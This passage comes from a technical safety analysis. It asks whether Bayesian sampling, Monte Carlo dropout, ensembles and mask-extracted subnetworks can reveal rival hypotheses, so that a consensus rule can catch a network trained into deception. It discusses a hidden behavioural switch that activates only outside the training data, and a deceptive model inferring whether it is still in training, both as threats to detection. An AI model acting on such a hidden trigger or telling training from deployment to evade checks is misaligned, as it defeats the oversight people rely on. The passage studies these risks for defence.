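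Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) tested whether training behaves this way in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) starts from random parameters and repeatedly adjusts them to reduce the error on a small batch of examples. The Bayesian alternative is to set all the parameters at random many times, without any training. Some functions come up far more often than others, and these frequencies serve as the prior. The posterior is the frequencies among only the networks that happen to fit all the training data.

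In the main experiment, Mingard and colleagues trained a million networks from different starting points to tell even from odd handwritten digits. They used 10,000 training images and stopped training each network when it made no errors on them. They then recorded how each network labelled 100 test images and counted each distinct set of 100 labels as a function, which gives 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible functions. A network with random weights would almost never fit all 10,000 training images, so they estimated the posterior with a Gaussian process, a mathematical model that exactly matches such random networks when their layers are infinitely wide.

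The two distributions were close. The same few tens of functions made up 90% of the probability in both. Their probabilities under SGD and under the posterior typically agreed to within a factor of ten, although the average function had a posterior probability of only about 10⁻³⁰. The probabilities were also correlated for other datasets, network designs and variants of SGD, with smaller differences that depended on settings such as the batch size. Mingard and colleagues concluded that the networks' preference for simple functions that generalize well comes mainly from the prior, not from SGD.

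For detecting deception, how the experiment defines a function matters more than how close the match is. It counts two networks as the same function if they label the 100 test images identically, even if one of them behaves differently on some trigger outside that set. The experiment therefore can't show how often training produces a network with such a trigger. A million runs also can't measure the probability of a function that appears once in a billion runs.

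Later work has questioned even the match for common functions. In *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, Peleg and Hein (2024) noted that practical networks are not infinitely wide, and sampled finite ones at random until they found some with no training errors. This is feasible only for tiny training sets. With 16 training images of the digits 0 and 7, the randomly sampled networks labelled about 83% of test images correctly, while properly initialized networks trained with SGD reached 96.3%. SGD evidently favoured functions that make up a small share of those that fit the training data.

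The gap between gradient descent and random sampling may shrink with more data. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, studied networks whose weights could only be +1 or −1, using a method from statistical physics to estimate how many settings of the weights give each level of accuracy. In their basic network for recognizing digits, gradient descent beat random sampling by 30 percentage points with 30 training images, but by only 13.5 points with 600. Most of their other comparisons showed a similar decline. These results concern accuracy, and two equally accurate networks can make different mistakes.

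Nobody can directly compare training a language model with drawing random parameters until some behave the same way, because a match is too unlikely. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, estimate that random parameters would reproduce the behaviour of Pythia 31M, a very small language model, with a probability of about one in 10 to the power of 360 million. They think training real networks probably does not sample from the posterior. They do find it reasonable that the chance of training ending up in a given region of good solutions is proportional to that region's share of the prior, even if the choice within the region is not Bayesian. Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, similarly argue that SGD settles locally into a modified posterior that also reflects which parameters it can reach.

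Hubinger's worry applies to hypotheses that have plenty of posterior weight but are hardly accessible to SGD. Retraining will not find them, however many networks we train. Hubinger also expected networks from the same training process to be highly correlated. Sampling faithfully from the posterior would not necessarily fix this, because a posterior concentrated on a few tens of functions also gives similar draws.

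### An average over hypotheses

On the third reading, the network's output is itself a posterior average. This is the best possible result of training in meta-learning, where a network trains on many tasks and learns to adapt to whichever one it is given. Each round picks a task at random, generates a sequence of observations from it, and has the network predict each observation from the earlier ones. The network is never told which task was picked. Its score is its log loss, the total surprise of the observations under its predictions.

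Suppose each task is a coin, and half the coins have two heads while the rest are fair. Out of 100 coins, about 75 land heads on the first toss, 50 of them two-headed and 25 fair. On the second toss, all 50 two-headed coins land heads again, as do about half of the 25 fair ones. So 62.5/75, or 5/6, of the coins that land heads once do so again. A Bayesian who saw one head would give the two-headed coin a weight of 2/3 and predict another head with probability 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 0.5, which is also 5/6. A network that learns the right frequencies will therefore match the Bayesian average, even though nobody programmed Bayes' rule into it.

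The general argument uses the KL divergence. Write p for the distribution of sequences that the whole procedure generates, including the random choice of task, and q for the network's distribution. The network's expected log loss exceeds the lowest possible value by exactly D(p‖q), so the best possible network has q equal to p. The prediction that p makes for the next observation is

p(next | past) = Σ P(task | past) × p(next | past, task),

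where the sum is over tasks. This is a mixture whose weights are the posterior probabilities of the tasks.

*Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) describes this as turning a hard problem of probabilistic inference into a regression problem. Prior-data fitted networks apply the same idea to whole datasets. They train on synthetic datasets drawn from a chosen prior, then make approximately Bayesian predictions on a new dataset without further training. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) explains that the updating happens in the network's activations, the numbers it computes as it reads the input, while its parameters stay fixed.

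The argument identifies the best predictor but does not prove that training finds it. *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) gives two conditions for this to happen. Some setting of the network's parameters must represent the Bayesian predictor, and training must converge to such a setting.

A network that meets both conditions keeps every task that the sequence has not ruled out and gives each its proper weight. But its output is an average, so the consensus rule could use the network only if each task's weight and prediction could be recovered from inside it.

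### Belief states inside transformers

In some small networks, the weights are recoverable. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on sequences from hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model moves at random between hidden states and emits a symbol at each step. An observer who knows the model but sees only the symbols can keep a belief state, which is a probability for each hidden state. If η is the current belief state, written as a row of probabilities, then after seeing symbol x it becomes

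η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**),

where T⁽ˣ⁾ is a table of the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state while emitting x, and **1** is a column of ones. The denominator makes the new probabilities sum to one.

With three hidden states, every belief state is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty about one state. For one such process, called Mess3, the possible belief states form a fractal. Shai and colleagues used linear regression to predict the correct belief state from the 64 numbers that the transformer holds at each position before it produces its output, and the predictions reproduced the fractal. The fractal emerged gradually over training, and it was still there when they fitted the regression on 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the predicted points collapsed to the centre of the triangle,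 so the regression was not imposing the shape.

A second process had 36 belief states, many of which implied the same probabilities for the next symbol but different probabilities for later ones. The transformer represented these states differently. Distances between its internal representations closely tracked those between the true belief states (R² = 0.95), but only weakly tracked differences in next-symbol predictions (R² = 0.31). The activations therefore contained information about the hypotheses that a single next-symbol prediction does not reveal. For this process, the researchers had to combine activations from all the layers to find that information.

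Shai and colleagues used toy processes with three to five hidden states and did not test how the network updates its beliefs. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) partly answered this question for Mess3. Exact Bayesian updating handles one symbol at a time, but a transformer's attention mechanism handles earlier symbols in parallel. In the paper's one-layer transformer, attention started from a baseline belief and added a separate correction for each earlier symbol, giving distant symbols less influence. The next stage of the network then brought this approximation close to the correct belief state.

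The researchers could recover the weights because they had built the process and knew the correct belief state for every sequence. Nobody knows the correct belief states for ordinary text. Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, therefore searched the language model Gemma-2-9B for groups of internal features whose activity formed a triangle or a similar shape with more corners. He then tested whether a point's position in the shape predicted the next word better than any single feature did. Five of 13 candidate groups passed on at least one of two sets of samples, and none of three random control groups did. One of the five seemed to track whether the text was in the first, second or third person. Pushing the activations towards a corner changed the model's text in the expected direction more often for this group than for any other, but a control group came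 fairly close. Levinson calls the evidence preliminary.

### Hypotheses about the context and about training

Shai and colleagues distinguish two kinds of inference. A predictor must learn the process that generates the data and then infer that process's current state. A transformer learns the process during training, by changing its parameters, and infers the state in its activations each time it reads a new sequence.

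Hypotheses can exist at two levels. A context-level hypothesis is about the current input, such as which coin produced these tosses or who is speaking in this text. A training-level hypothesis is about what the training was meant to teach, and is a complete rule for responding to every possible context. A network may average over many hypotheses at the context level while being a single fixed hypothesis at the training level.

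Suppose that no coin sequence in training was longer than 100 tosses. One network computes the Bayesian average at every toss. Another does the same for the first 100 tosses, then predicts tails with certainty from toss 101 onwards. After one head, both give a probability of 5/6 to a second, and both can represent the same belief states about the coin. They have the same log loss in training because they make the same predictions on every training sequence. The proof that the Bayesian average is the best predictor doesn't favor the first network, since it applies only to sequences that training can generate. But after 100 heads in a row, the first network predicts another head with near certainty, while the second predicts tails.

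Training produces one of these networks and discards the other. If we get the second, its belief state at toss 100 would contain an accurate estimate of whether the coin is two-headed or fair, but no sign of the switch to come, because the first network's rule is not one of the hypotheses it averages. Deception concerns the training level, so a well-calibrated average over contexts does not provide the disagreement that the consensus rule needs. The same applies when a transformer's predictions look like a weighted average of memorizing and generalizing predictors. Special training methods might make one network carry several training-level hypotheses, but ordinary training does not aim to.

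One way around this would be to move the question from training to context. A participant in the 2021 discussion proposed training a network on many different synthetic worlds drawn from a simplicity prior, with rewards for good predictions and no reward for asking for help. The network would learn to predict only when the plausible hypotheses about its current world agreed. The real world would be another context. If it came from the same distribution as the synthetic worlds, a deceptive network could not tell deployment from training, so it would never know when it could safely change its behaviour.

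Hubinger replied that a competitive system would need real information, such as text from the internet, and could use it to work out the date and whether it was still in training. His doubts about relying on a single trained network also apply to the cautious predictor, because it would be one training-level hypothesis that gradient descent chose from all those that had behaved cautiously in the synthetic worlds.

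## Do dropout subnetworks form a committee?

Retraining a network from new random starting points can produce several hypotheses, but each one requires another training run. Dropout, a training technique from the early 2010s, seems to require far less computation, because a single run trains a huge number of overlapping networks. If those networks were distinct hypotheses, the consensus rule could use them.

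### How dropout works

A neural network consists of layers of units, each of which computes one number from the outputs of the layer before. Dropout switches off a random selection of units while the network trains:

1. For each training example, keep each unit with probability p and set the output of the others to zero. The choice of which units to keep is called a mask.
2. Compute the prediction of what remains, which is called a subnetwork.
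3. Adjust the subnetwork's parameters to reduce its error, then switch the other units back on.

In *Dropout*, Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues (2014) wanted to prevent overfitting, which happens when a network learns accidental features of its training examples that don't hold elsewhere. With dropout, any of the other units may be missing during training, so each unit has to compute something useful on its own. On a standard handwritten-digit recognition test, dropout cut the error rate from 1.60% to 1.35%.

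A network with n units has 2ⁿ subnetworks. With 1,000 units that is about 10³⁰¹, so training reaches any given subnetwork "very rarely, if at all", as Srivastava and colleagues put it. But the subnetworks share parameters, so a training step on one also changes every other subnetwork that uses the parameters it updates.

After training, dropout keeps all the units on and rescales the parameters so that each unit's average input is the same as during training. A single pass through this full network approximates an average over all the subnetworks. Srivastava and colleagues explain that this average weights the subnetworks equally, unlike a Bayesian average.

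### Monte Carlo dropout

Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, proposed leaving dropout on after training. Their method, Monte Carlo dropout, runs the same input through the network many times with a new random mask each time. The average of the outputs is the prediction, and their variance measures the network's uncertainty. For numerical predictions, the method also adds a constant to the variance to account for noise in the data. A system could then pass uncertain inputs, such as unclear zip codes on letters, to a person. This resembles the consensus rule, with random subnetworks in place of hypotheses.

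Their justification comes from variational inference, a way to approximate a posterior that is too complicated to compute. We choose a simpler family of distributions and find the member q with the smallest KL divergence from q to the posterior. This is equivalent to minimizing

−(average of log P(data | parameters) under q) + D(q‖prior).

The first term rewards parameters that fit the data, and the second penalizes distributions that differ from the prior. Gal and Ghahramani chose a family in which a sample from q is one full set of parameters with those attached to randomly chosen units set to zero. Sampling from q is then the same as applying a dropout mask. They estimated the first term with one random mask per example, and the second became weight decay, a common penalty on large parameters. The result is the ordinary dropout loss with weight decay. On this reading, training a network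 with dropout already fits an approximate posterior, which then only needs to be sampled.

In one demonstration, networks trained on about 200 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide at Mauna Loa in Hawaii made a prediction far beyond the data. With dropout off, the prediction was confident but senseless. Turning dropout on did not make the value sensible, but it produced a wide spread of predictions that indicated the uncertainty.

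### A spread that ignores the evidence

The closest member of a family can still be a poor approximation. Ian Osband objected in 2016 that the spread of dropout predictions reflects the dropout rate, not the amount of data. Suppose a model simply outputs its single parameter, every observation is 1, and the fitted parameter is 1. With a dropout rate of 0.5, each pass either sets the parameter to 0 or doubles it, which keeps the average at 1. Each pass therefore outputs 0 or 2, whether the model has learned from ten observations or ten million.

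These numbers assume that we fitted the parameter without dropout. Fitting it with dropout changes them, but the problem remains. *Deep Insights*, a chapter of Gal's doctoral thesis, solves linear regression exactly. With one parameter, a standard normal prior and noise with a standard deviation of 1, its formulas give outputs of 0 or N/(N + 1) after N observations. The table compares the resulting standard deviations with the correct ones.

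| | 10 observations | 100 observations | 10 million observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Bayesian posterior | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.0003 |
| Dropout with a fixed rate of 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Dropout with a learned rate | 0.09 | less than 10⁻¹⁰ | practically 0 |

At a fixed dropout rate, the spread of predictions even grows slightly as data arrive. Half of the forward passes output 0, although every observation is evidence against that prediction. A Bayesian who began with equal weights on 0 and 1 would give 0 a weight of less than 1% after ten observations.

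In *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018) prove a general version. If we copy every example in a dataset, the average loss per example stays the same, so training with dropout arrives at the same distribution of predictions. They admit that the result is "somewhat contrived", since new data are rarely exact copies of old data. But it means that dropout gives the same distribution of predictions after one observation as after a thousand identical ones, which is a problem for a learner that must decide when it has asked for enough help.

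The spread also depends on the size of the model. If 100 parameters contribute 0.01 each to the prediction of 1, the effects of dropping them partly cancel out, so the standard deviation falls from 1 to 0.1 with no new evidence.

### Learning the dropout rate

Defenders of the method agree that a fixed rate is a problem. Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017), in *Concrete Dropout*, call it a degeneracy and fit the rate to the data instead. Earlier work had tried several rates and kept the one that did best on held-out data, which takes a lot of computation for large networks. *Concrete Dropout* replaces each on-off switch with a number that is usually close to 0 or 1, so gradient descent can adjust the rate along with the other parameters. One term in the loss pulls the rate towards 0.5, but its influence weakens as the number of examples grows. When they fitted networks to a straight line with added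 noise, the learned rates were near 0.5 with ten examples and between 0.2 and 0.4 with 10,000, and the uncertainty estimate also fell.

*Deep Insights* shows that in linear regression the best dropout rate goes to zero as the amount of data grows without limit, so the spread disappears, as it should. This answers Osband's objection in the limit, but Osband and colleagues reply that it doesn't guarantee how quickly the approximation improves or how large its error is with finite data. In the one-parameter example, the spread is almost zero after 100 observations, when it should still be 0.1. The learned rate also depends on the size of the model as well as on the data, because the pull towards 0.5 is stronger in larger models.

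The thesis also reports mixed results from choosing the rate this way. In one setting, the variational objective favoured a rate of 0.5 over no dropout, although the network predicted held-out data better without dropout. Many users instead choose the rate that makes the network most accurate, as *Bayesian classification of astronomical spectra with class uncertainties* (2026) did in settling on 12.5%. This is sensible for getting accurate predictions, but it doesn't test whether the spread is larger where evidence is missing.

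### Where the data are missing

A learned dropout rate changes how far apart the samples are, but they all still come from one set of parameters. Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021) illustrate this in *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?* with a ten-parameter model, which dropout turns into 2¹⁰ = 1,024 functions. None of these is the true function, so the approximate posterior assigns it zero probability.

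That alone is not decisive, because five separately trained networks would almost certainly miss the exact truth too, and a close approximation might be good enough. The positions of the 1,024 functions are a more serious problem, because training chooses one full set of parameters and every other function is a copy of it with some parameters set to zero. Dropout therefore produces many separate clusters even if the true posterior has only one, and it generally cannot match a posterior with two clusters far apart. Le Folgoc and colleagues conclude that the method draws its masks from a prior and never updates them. *Variational Bayesian dropout pitfalls and fixes* adds that the variational objective is ill-defined, because the approximation puts all its probability on isolated points, to which the true posterior gives none.

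These flaws would matter less if the spread still rose where data were missing. Foong and colleagues (2019) prove in *Pathologies of Factorised Gaussian and MC Dropout Posteriors in Bayesian Neural Networks* that, for one simple kind of network, the spread cannot rise in a gap between two regions of low uncertainty. The network has one hidden layer of units whose output is zero up to some threshold and then rises in a straight line. Dropout switches the units on and off independently, so the variance of the prediction is the sum of the variances from each unit. Plotted against the input, each unit's variance is flat on one side and curves upwards on the other, so the sum cannot have a hump in the middle.

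The proof does not cover deeper networks, but small ones can show the same behaviour. In *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025) trained networks with two hidden layers on 15, 50 or 150 points from a curve, leaving a gap in the middle. They compared dropout with two Bayesian methods that are practical for small problems. Both Bayesian methods became less certain inside the gap and beyond the ends of the data, while the spread of dropout's predictions stayed nearly constant.

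Combining networks trained from different random starts largely restored the expected pattern, and the match was closer with dropout turned off, so the useful disagreement came from retraining. These are toy problems, and Djupskås and colleagues say that rejecting the method altogether would take more experiments.

### Samples from one run and separate runs

Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, made a similar comparison with image classifiers. They trained three designs of network on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, reaching accuracies of 64%, 71% and 90%. They then made variants of each trained network by applying dropout at randomly chosen rates, and by three other methods that perturb its parameters. They measured each variant's accuracy and how often it labelled an image differently from the original network. They did the same for networks trained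 from different random starts.

The variants' predictions stayed close to those of the network they came from. Variants that disagreed with it more often were less accurate. Separately trained networks achieved a much better combination of disagreement and accuracy, and their advantage was larger on harder image sets and with more powerful networks.

According to formulas in the paper, if a copy of the network with 71% accuracy changes some of its labels at random, its accuracy has to fall to about 61% for it to disagree with the original on 15% of images. A second network with 71% accuracy and completely unrelated errors would disagree with the original on 49%. Separately trained networks disagree less than that, but they can disagree without becoming less accurate. Fort and colleagues also found that a refined version of the noisy-copy model, in which wrong labels change more readily than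 right ones, fitted samples from around a single network surprisingly well. Output variance would produce this pattern, with one hypothesis giving slightly corrupted answers.

They also took networks trained on CIFAR-10 and tested them on photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of its classes. Disagreement, measured using the KL divergence, was 0.384 for five separate training runs and between 0.034 and 0.155 for samples from a single run, depending on the method. These figures exclude dropout, whose results the paper shows only in charts.

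Dropout samples stay close together partly because they share most of their units. If each unit is kept with probability p = 0.9, a random subnetwork contains on average 90% of the units in any other. Training also pushes every subnetwork it samples towards the same labels, so the network learns to make the same prediction whichever units are missing.

The other reason is that the subnetworks come from a single region of good solutions. We can picture the loss as a landscape, where each location is a setting of the parameters and the height is the loss. Gradient descent moves downhill into one basin, and dropout samples points around where it stops. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a review, describes networks from different random starts as reaching different basins separated by high-loss barriers. Researchers have found curved low-loss paths around the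 barriers, but Fort and colleagues show that the predictions change along these paths. Ensembles of five networks are common in practice, according to the review.

### Dropout under the consensus rule

Dropout subnetworks meet the first two of the four requirements. Each mask defines a complete rule that we can run separately, and all the rules can make predictions on the same input before the learner acts.

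However, each subnetwork is weighted by its dropout probability, which is pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ if it keeps k of the n units, and at a fixed rate no observation changes this. Suppose we applied the consensus rule to a network with 1,000 units, using p = 0.9 and α = 0.05. The full network has the most weight, and each subnetwork that lacks a single unit has one ninth as much. The top set would consist of the full network and eleven of these subnetworks. They would hardly ever disagree, so the imitator would hardly ever query. Lowering α would eventually add subnetworks with so many missing units that they no longer fit the training data. The imitator would then query more often, but because of the damage to the network and not because plausible hypotheses differed.

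Dropout also fails the retention requirement. Even if the data do not refute a rival hypothesis in another basin, random masks around the trained network are unlikely to produce it. A deliberate search for masks might find subnetworks that random sampling misses, but it would also start from the trained parameters. If training has settled on a deceptive hypothesis, the dropout samples are damaged versions of it, and nothing ensures that they include the true hypothesis.

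### Dropout in current language models

Most large language models no longer use dropout during pretraining, the main stage of training. BERT, GPT-2 and T5, released between 2018 and 2020, used a dropout rate of 0.1. Dropout helps most when a network sees the same examples many times and starts to overfit, but modern pretraining typically goes through its data only once. In *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025) trained models of up to 1.4 billion parameters with and without dropout. The models without it predicted text better and did better on tests of grammar and question answering. Using dropout for only the first 35% of training also made the models worse.

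*Don't Drop Dropout* (2026) confirms that standard dropout has largely disappeared from state-of-the-art pretraining. The paper is about a different technique, which skips whole layers during training so that the finished model can run with fewer layers.

Researchers can still switch dropout on after training. *Distilling What Matters* (2026), which trains language models to copy selected outputs of larger ones, uses this method to measure the larger models' epistemic uncertainty. It sets the dropout rate in their attention layers to 0.1, runs the same text several times and calculates the mutual information from the different predictions. The paper notes that this guarantees some variation even in models shipped with dropout disabled. But the one-parameter model also varies from pass to pass, however much data it has learned from. The variational argument doesn't apply either, because it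 requires training to have minimized the dropout loss. If pretraining never used dropout, the subnetworks were never trained to make predictions on their own, so the spread of their predictions shows how the model responds to damage. That spread may still help identify fragile predictions.

Another option is to add dropout during fine-tuning, a shorter stage of training on more specific data. *As If We've Met Before* (2025) does this to detect whether a language model was trained on a file. It fine-tunes the model to give yes-or-no answers about snippets of text, and compares Monte Carlo dropout with an ensemble and a newer method, Bayesian low-rank adaptation. But its final measure is aleatoric uncertainty, which does not capture disagreement between the sampled models.

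Bayesian low-rank adaptation fine-tunes a small set of added parameters, called an adapter, and learns a distribution over them. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes a related method that converts an existing adapter into a Bayesian one without retraining. Both methods let the data influence how much the parameters vary, unlike dropout at a fixed rate. But every sampled model contains the same pretrained network, so the samples can represent different hypotheses about the fine-tuning task while sharing whatever hypothesis the network learned in pretraining.

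## Does a wide network average over subnetworks that can be extracted?

Random dropout masks give damaged copies of one hypothesis, but if a large network averages the outputs of several internal predictors, a deliberate search for masks might separate them. Kirsch proposes that wide networks, which have many units in each layer, contain such predictors. Each unit sums the outputs of many units in the previous layer, so a wide layer could average internal predictors much as an ensemble averages separately trained networks. Kirsch calls this implicit ensembling. It would explain why large networks trained from different random starts disagree so little, and it suggests that the disagreement lost to averaging might be recoverable from a single network.

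### Why averaging hides disagreement

Kirsch starts with explicit ensembles, where we know that averaging takes place. Take several groups of M networks, all trained from different random starts. Each group predicts with its average:

p(y | x, group i) = (1/M) Σⱼ p(y | x, network j in group i).

As M grows, each group's average approaches the average over all the networks that the training procedure could produce. The groups' averages therefore converge, no matter how much the predictions of the networks within each group differ. Kirsch calls this epistemic uncertainty collapse.

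The disagreement still exists inside the groups. The chain rule for mutual information splits the total into two parts:

I[Y; network] = I[Y; group] + I[Y; network | group].

The first term on the right is the disagreement between groups, and the second is the average disagreement within them. Suppose training is equally likely to produce a network that always predicts heads or one that always predicts tails. The total disagreement is one bit, and with many groups it divides as follows:

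| Networks per group | Between groups (bits) | Within groups (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.22 | 0.78 |
| 100 | 0.007 | 0.993 |

With 100 networks per group, every group gives heads a probability close to 0.5, which is what we would predict for a coin known to be fair. The consensus rule would query about 6% of the time if we applied it to two such groups, but it would always query if we applied it to the individual networks with a small enough α.

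### Disagreement in larger models

Kirsch tested this on real networks by dividing 24 image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 into groups, ranging from 24 groups of one to two groups of twelve. Larger groups disagreed less with each other on unfamiliar photographs of house numbers. The direction of this result was guaranteed, because merging groups can never increase the disagreement between them. Disagreement between larger groups was also slightly less useful for telling house numbers from CIFAR-10 pictures. The same collapse in disagreement occurred with random forests, which average many decision trees, so it isn't specific to neural networks.

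A second experiment varied the width of single networks. At each width, Kirsch trained ten small networks on handwritten digits from different random starts, then measured their mutual information on digits and on pictures of clothing.

| Width | Accuracy on digits | Disagreement on digits | Disagreement on clothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 98% | 0.040 | 0.228 |
| 8 times | 98.5% | 0.018 | 0.162 |
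| 64 times | 98.6% | 0.010 | 0.114 |
| 128 times | 98.5% | 0.010 | 0.110 |

Disagreement on clothing halved, although none of the networks had learned anything about clothing. A system that asked for help above a fixed level of disagreement would therefore ask less often with wider networks. But disagreement on digits fell even faster, and the chance that a random clothing picture produced more disagreement than a random digit rose slightly, from 82% to 85%. Mohammed Fellaji and Frédéric Pennerath, whose digit experiment Kirsch reproduced, found a significant deterioration for similar networks trained on CIFAR-10.

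Disagreement between language models declines more slowly with size. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) measures disagreement between models of similar size in several public families. Its fitted curves imply that a tenfold increase in size reduces disagreement by 24% to 37%, depending on the family. The avoidable error that remains after combining the models falls faster, by 42% to 53%. Disagreement therefore accounts for a growing share of the models' avoidable error as they get larger, although measuring it can't detect errors that all the models share.

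### What a wide network averages

Wide networks could also agree for a reason unrelated to rival predictors. In one mathematical theory of infinitely wide networks, training leads to the same function from every random start, under certain conditions. Kirsch suggests that diverse predictors might still exist inside such networks, hidden by averaging, but calls the connection speculative.

In one simplified case, a wide network is an average of narrower ones. *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss, 2024) studies networks with a layer of fixed random features, where training adjusts only the final layer. If each network has more features than there are training examples, the average of infinitely many of them makes exactly the same predictions as a single infinitely wide network. The variance among the narrow networks' predictions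 therefore equals the expected squared difference between a narrow network's prediction and the infinitely wide network's. This variance measures how much a prediction would change with more features, and it matches a Bayesian measure of uncertainty only under special assumptions about those features.

The equivalence fails for ordinary networks, which also learn their features. *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales* (2023) reports that wider networks depend less on their random initialization. Combining several narrow networks also removes this dependence, but the combination still performs worse than a single wide network, so a wide network must do more than average narrower ones.

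Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues (2021), in *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks*, looked for averaging inside trained image classifiers by keeping a random selection of units in the last hidden layer and switching off the others, without retraining. In a CIFAR-10 network with 512 such units, about 100 were enough to classify almost all the training images correctly. Large enough selections carried nearly the same information and differed only by small, independent noise. The researchers call these selections clones and propose that wider networks perform better because they average over more clones, much as averaging repeated measurements reduces error.

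This is good evidence of internal averaging, but over noisy copies of one set of features. Such copies could also explain some of the collapse. If each network contained many noisy copies of a single hypothesis, a wider network would average away more of the noise, and networks trained from different starts would disagree less.

### Extracting an ensemble

Random selections produce clones, so Kirsch searched for masks that differ. The method, called implicit ensemble extraction, works as follows:

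1. Take one trained digit network, here at 64 times the base width.
2. For each of ten subnetworks, attach a switch to every input and every output of each layer. A weight stays on only if the switches at both its ends are on.
3. Use gradient descent to adjust the switches, rewarding accuracy on the training images and differences between the ten masks. The weights themselves never change.

The ten subnetworks disagreed with one another nearly as much as ten separately trained networks of the same width, even though they came from a single training run. But at 64 times the base width, separately trained networks have already lost half their disagreement on clothing, so the masks recovered only that reduced level and did not undo the collapse. The extracted ensemble's total uncertainty was also worse at distinguishing clothing from digits than the original network's. Kirsch suggests that the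 masks may have left out some of the original weights.

Kirsch used no masks for four large pretrained vision models. These models compute features for each tile in a grid laid over the image, then average those features across tiles before classifying. Without the averaging step, each tile gives its own classification, so the tiles or groups of tiles can serve as an ensemble. Kirsch tested whether the models were more accurate on images where the tiles' classifications agreed.

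For the three models based on ResNet, a common image-recognition design, the largest ensembles, which had 49 tiles, ranked images better overall than the original model's entropy did. But the ensembles' confidence matched their accuracy less well, and adjusting the original model's confidence removed much of the ensembles' advantage. The fourth model, which uses a transformer, needed a different measure that gave some tiles more weight. Kirsch calls the results "mixed but promising".

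Tiles are also poor stand-ins for hypotheses because they use different parts of the image. If one tile is centred on a dog and another on a ball, their predictions may differ even though the same rule produced both. The consensus rule requires predictions from different hypotheses on the same input.

Kirsch concludes that the extraction results are consistent with implicit ensembling but do not prove that it causes the collapse in wide networks.

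### Do masks find hypotheses or create them?

The digit experiment rewarded masks for being different from one another, so their differences are weak evidence that the network contained rival hypotheses before the search. Searching for a mask is a kind of training, and it can work even on a network that has learned nothing. *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets* (2019) found that a well-chosen mask let a network with random weights recognize handwritten digits far better than chance.

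Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, extended this to ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They gave every random weight a score and kept the 30% of weights with the highest scores, using gradient descent to adjust the scores but not the weights. The best subnetwork reached 73.3% accuracy, the same as a fully trained network of about the same size.

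Their explanation is that a large network has an enormous number of subnetworks. Suppose each subnetwork has a tiny probability q of being close enough to a good trained network. With S subnetworks, the chance that none is close enough is roughly (1 − q)ˢ, which approaches zero as the network gets wider because S grows so quickly. The same argument applies to any rule that a network the size of the trained one can compute. A wide enough random network would therefore contain subnetworks for rules that contradict each other, although it has learned none of them.

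Transformers behave similarly. Shen, Yao and colleagues (2021), in *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?*, found masks that let a random one-layer transformer translate between languages. With a pretrained layer for representing words, the masked transformer achieved 98% of the score of a small trained transformer on one benchmark.

Kirsch's masks are much less flexible than these. Going by the layer sizes in the paper, each mask has about 13,000 switches for 11.6 million weights, while Ramanujan and colleagues chose separately whether to keep each weight. Kirsch's masks are therefore less able to create a hypothesis from scratch. But the digit network already had useful features, and 13,000 switches might be enough to recombine them into rules that the full network never used.

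An obvious control is to run the same search on an untrained network of the same shape. *Break It Down* (2023) used this control because success on a random network would mean that the subnetworks' behaviour did not depend on what the original model had learned. Masks passed this test in *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks* (2021), where they were much less accurate at analysing sentence structure and recognizing names on random language models than on a pretrained one. The weights they kept were concentrated in particular layers of the pretrained model, but spread evenly through a model whose main layers had been reset. Kirsch reports no such control.

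Even if the digit masks passed, we would know only that they depended on learned weights. They could still be new combinations of features. A stricter control would use two wide networks with known contents. The first would consist of ten separately trained narrow networks placed side by side, with no connections between them and a final step that averages their outputs. The second would contain ten copies of one narrow network, arranged the same way. A search that finds existing hypotheses should recover the ten different networks from the first and find almost no disagreement in the second. If it finds similar disagreement in both, the search is creating hypotheses.

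A created hypothesis could still be useful to the consensus rule, which needs the true hypothesis in its set regardless of where it came from. But the mask search rewards differences between masks, and two very different masks can compute the same function, as clones show. The search doesn't guarantee that the ten subnetworks include the true hypothesis, and it doesn't assign them posterior weights.

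### Extraction from language models

In *Your Language Model Secretly Contains Personality Subnetworks*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026) extracted masks from language models with 8 to 14 billion parameters without gradient descent. They ran text in the style of a particular personality through the model, scored each weight by its size and the average activity of its input, and switched off the lowest-scoring weights. The remaining subnetwork often expressed the chosen personality better than the full model prompted with a description of it. Masks for opposite traits, such as introversion and extraversion, differed by only about 1%.

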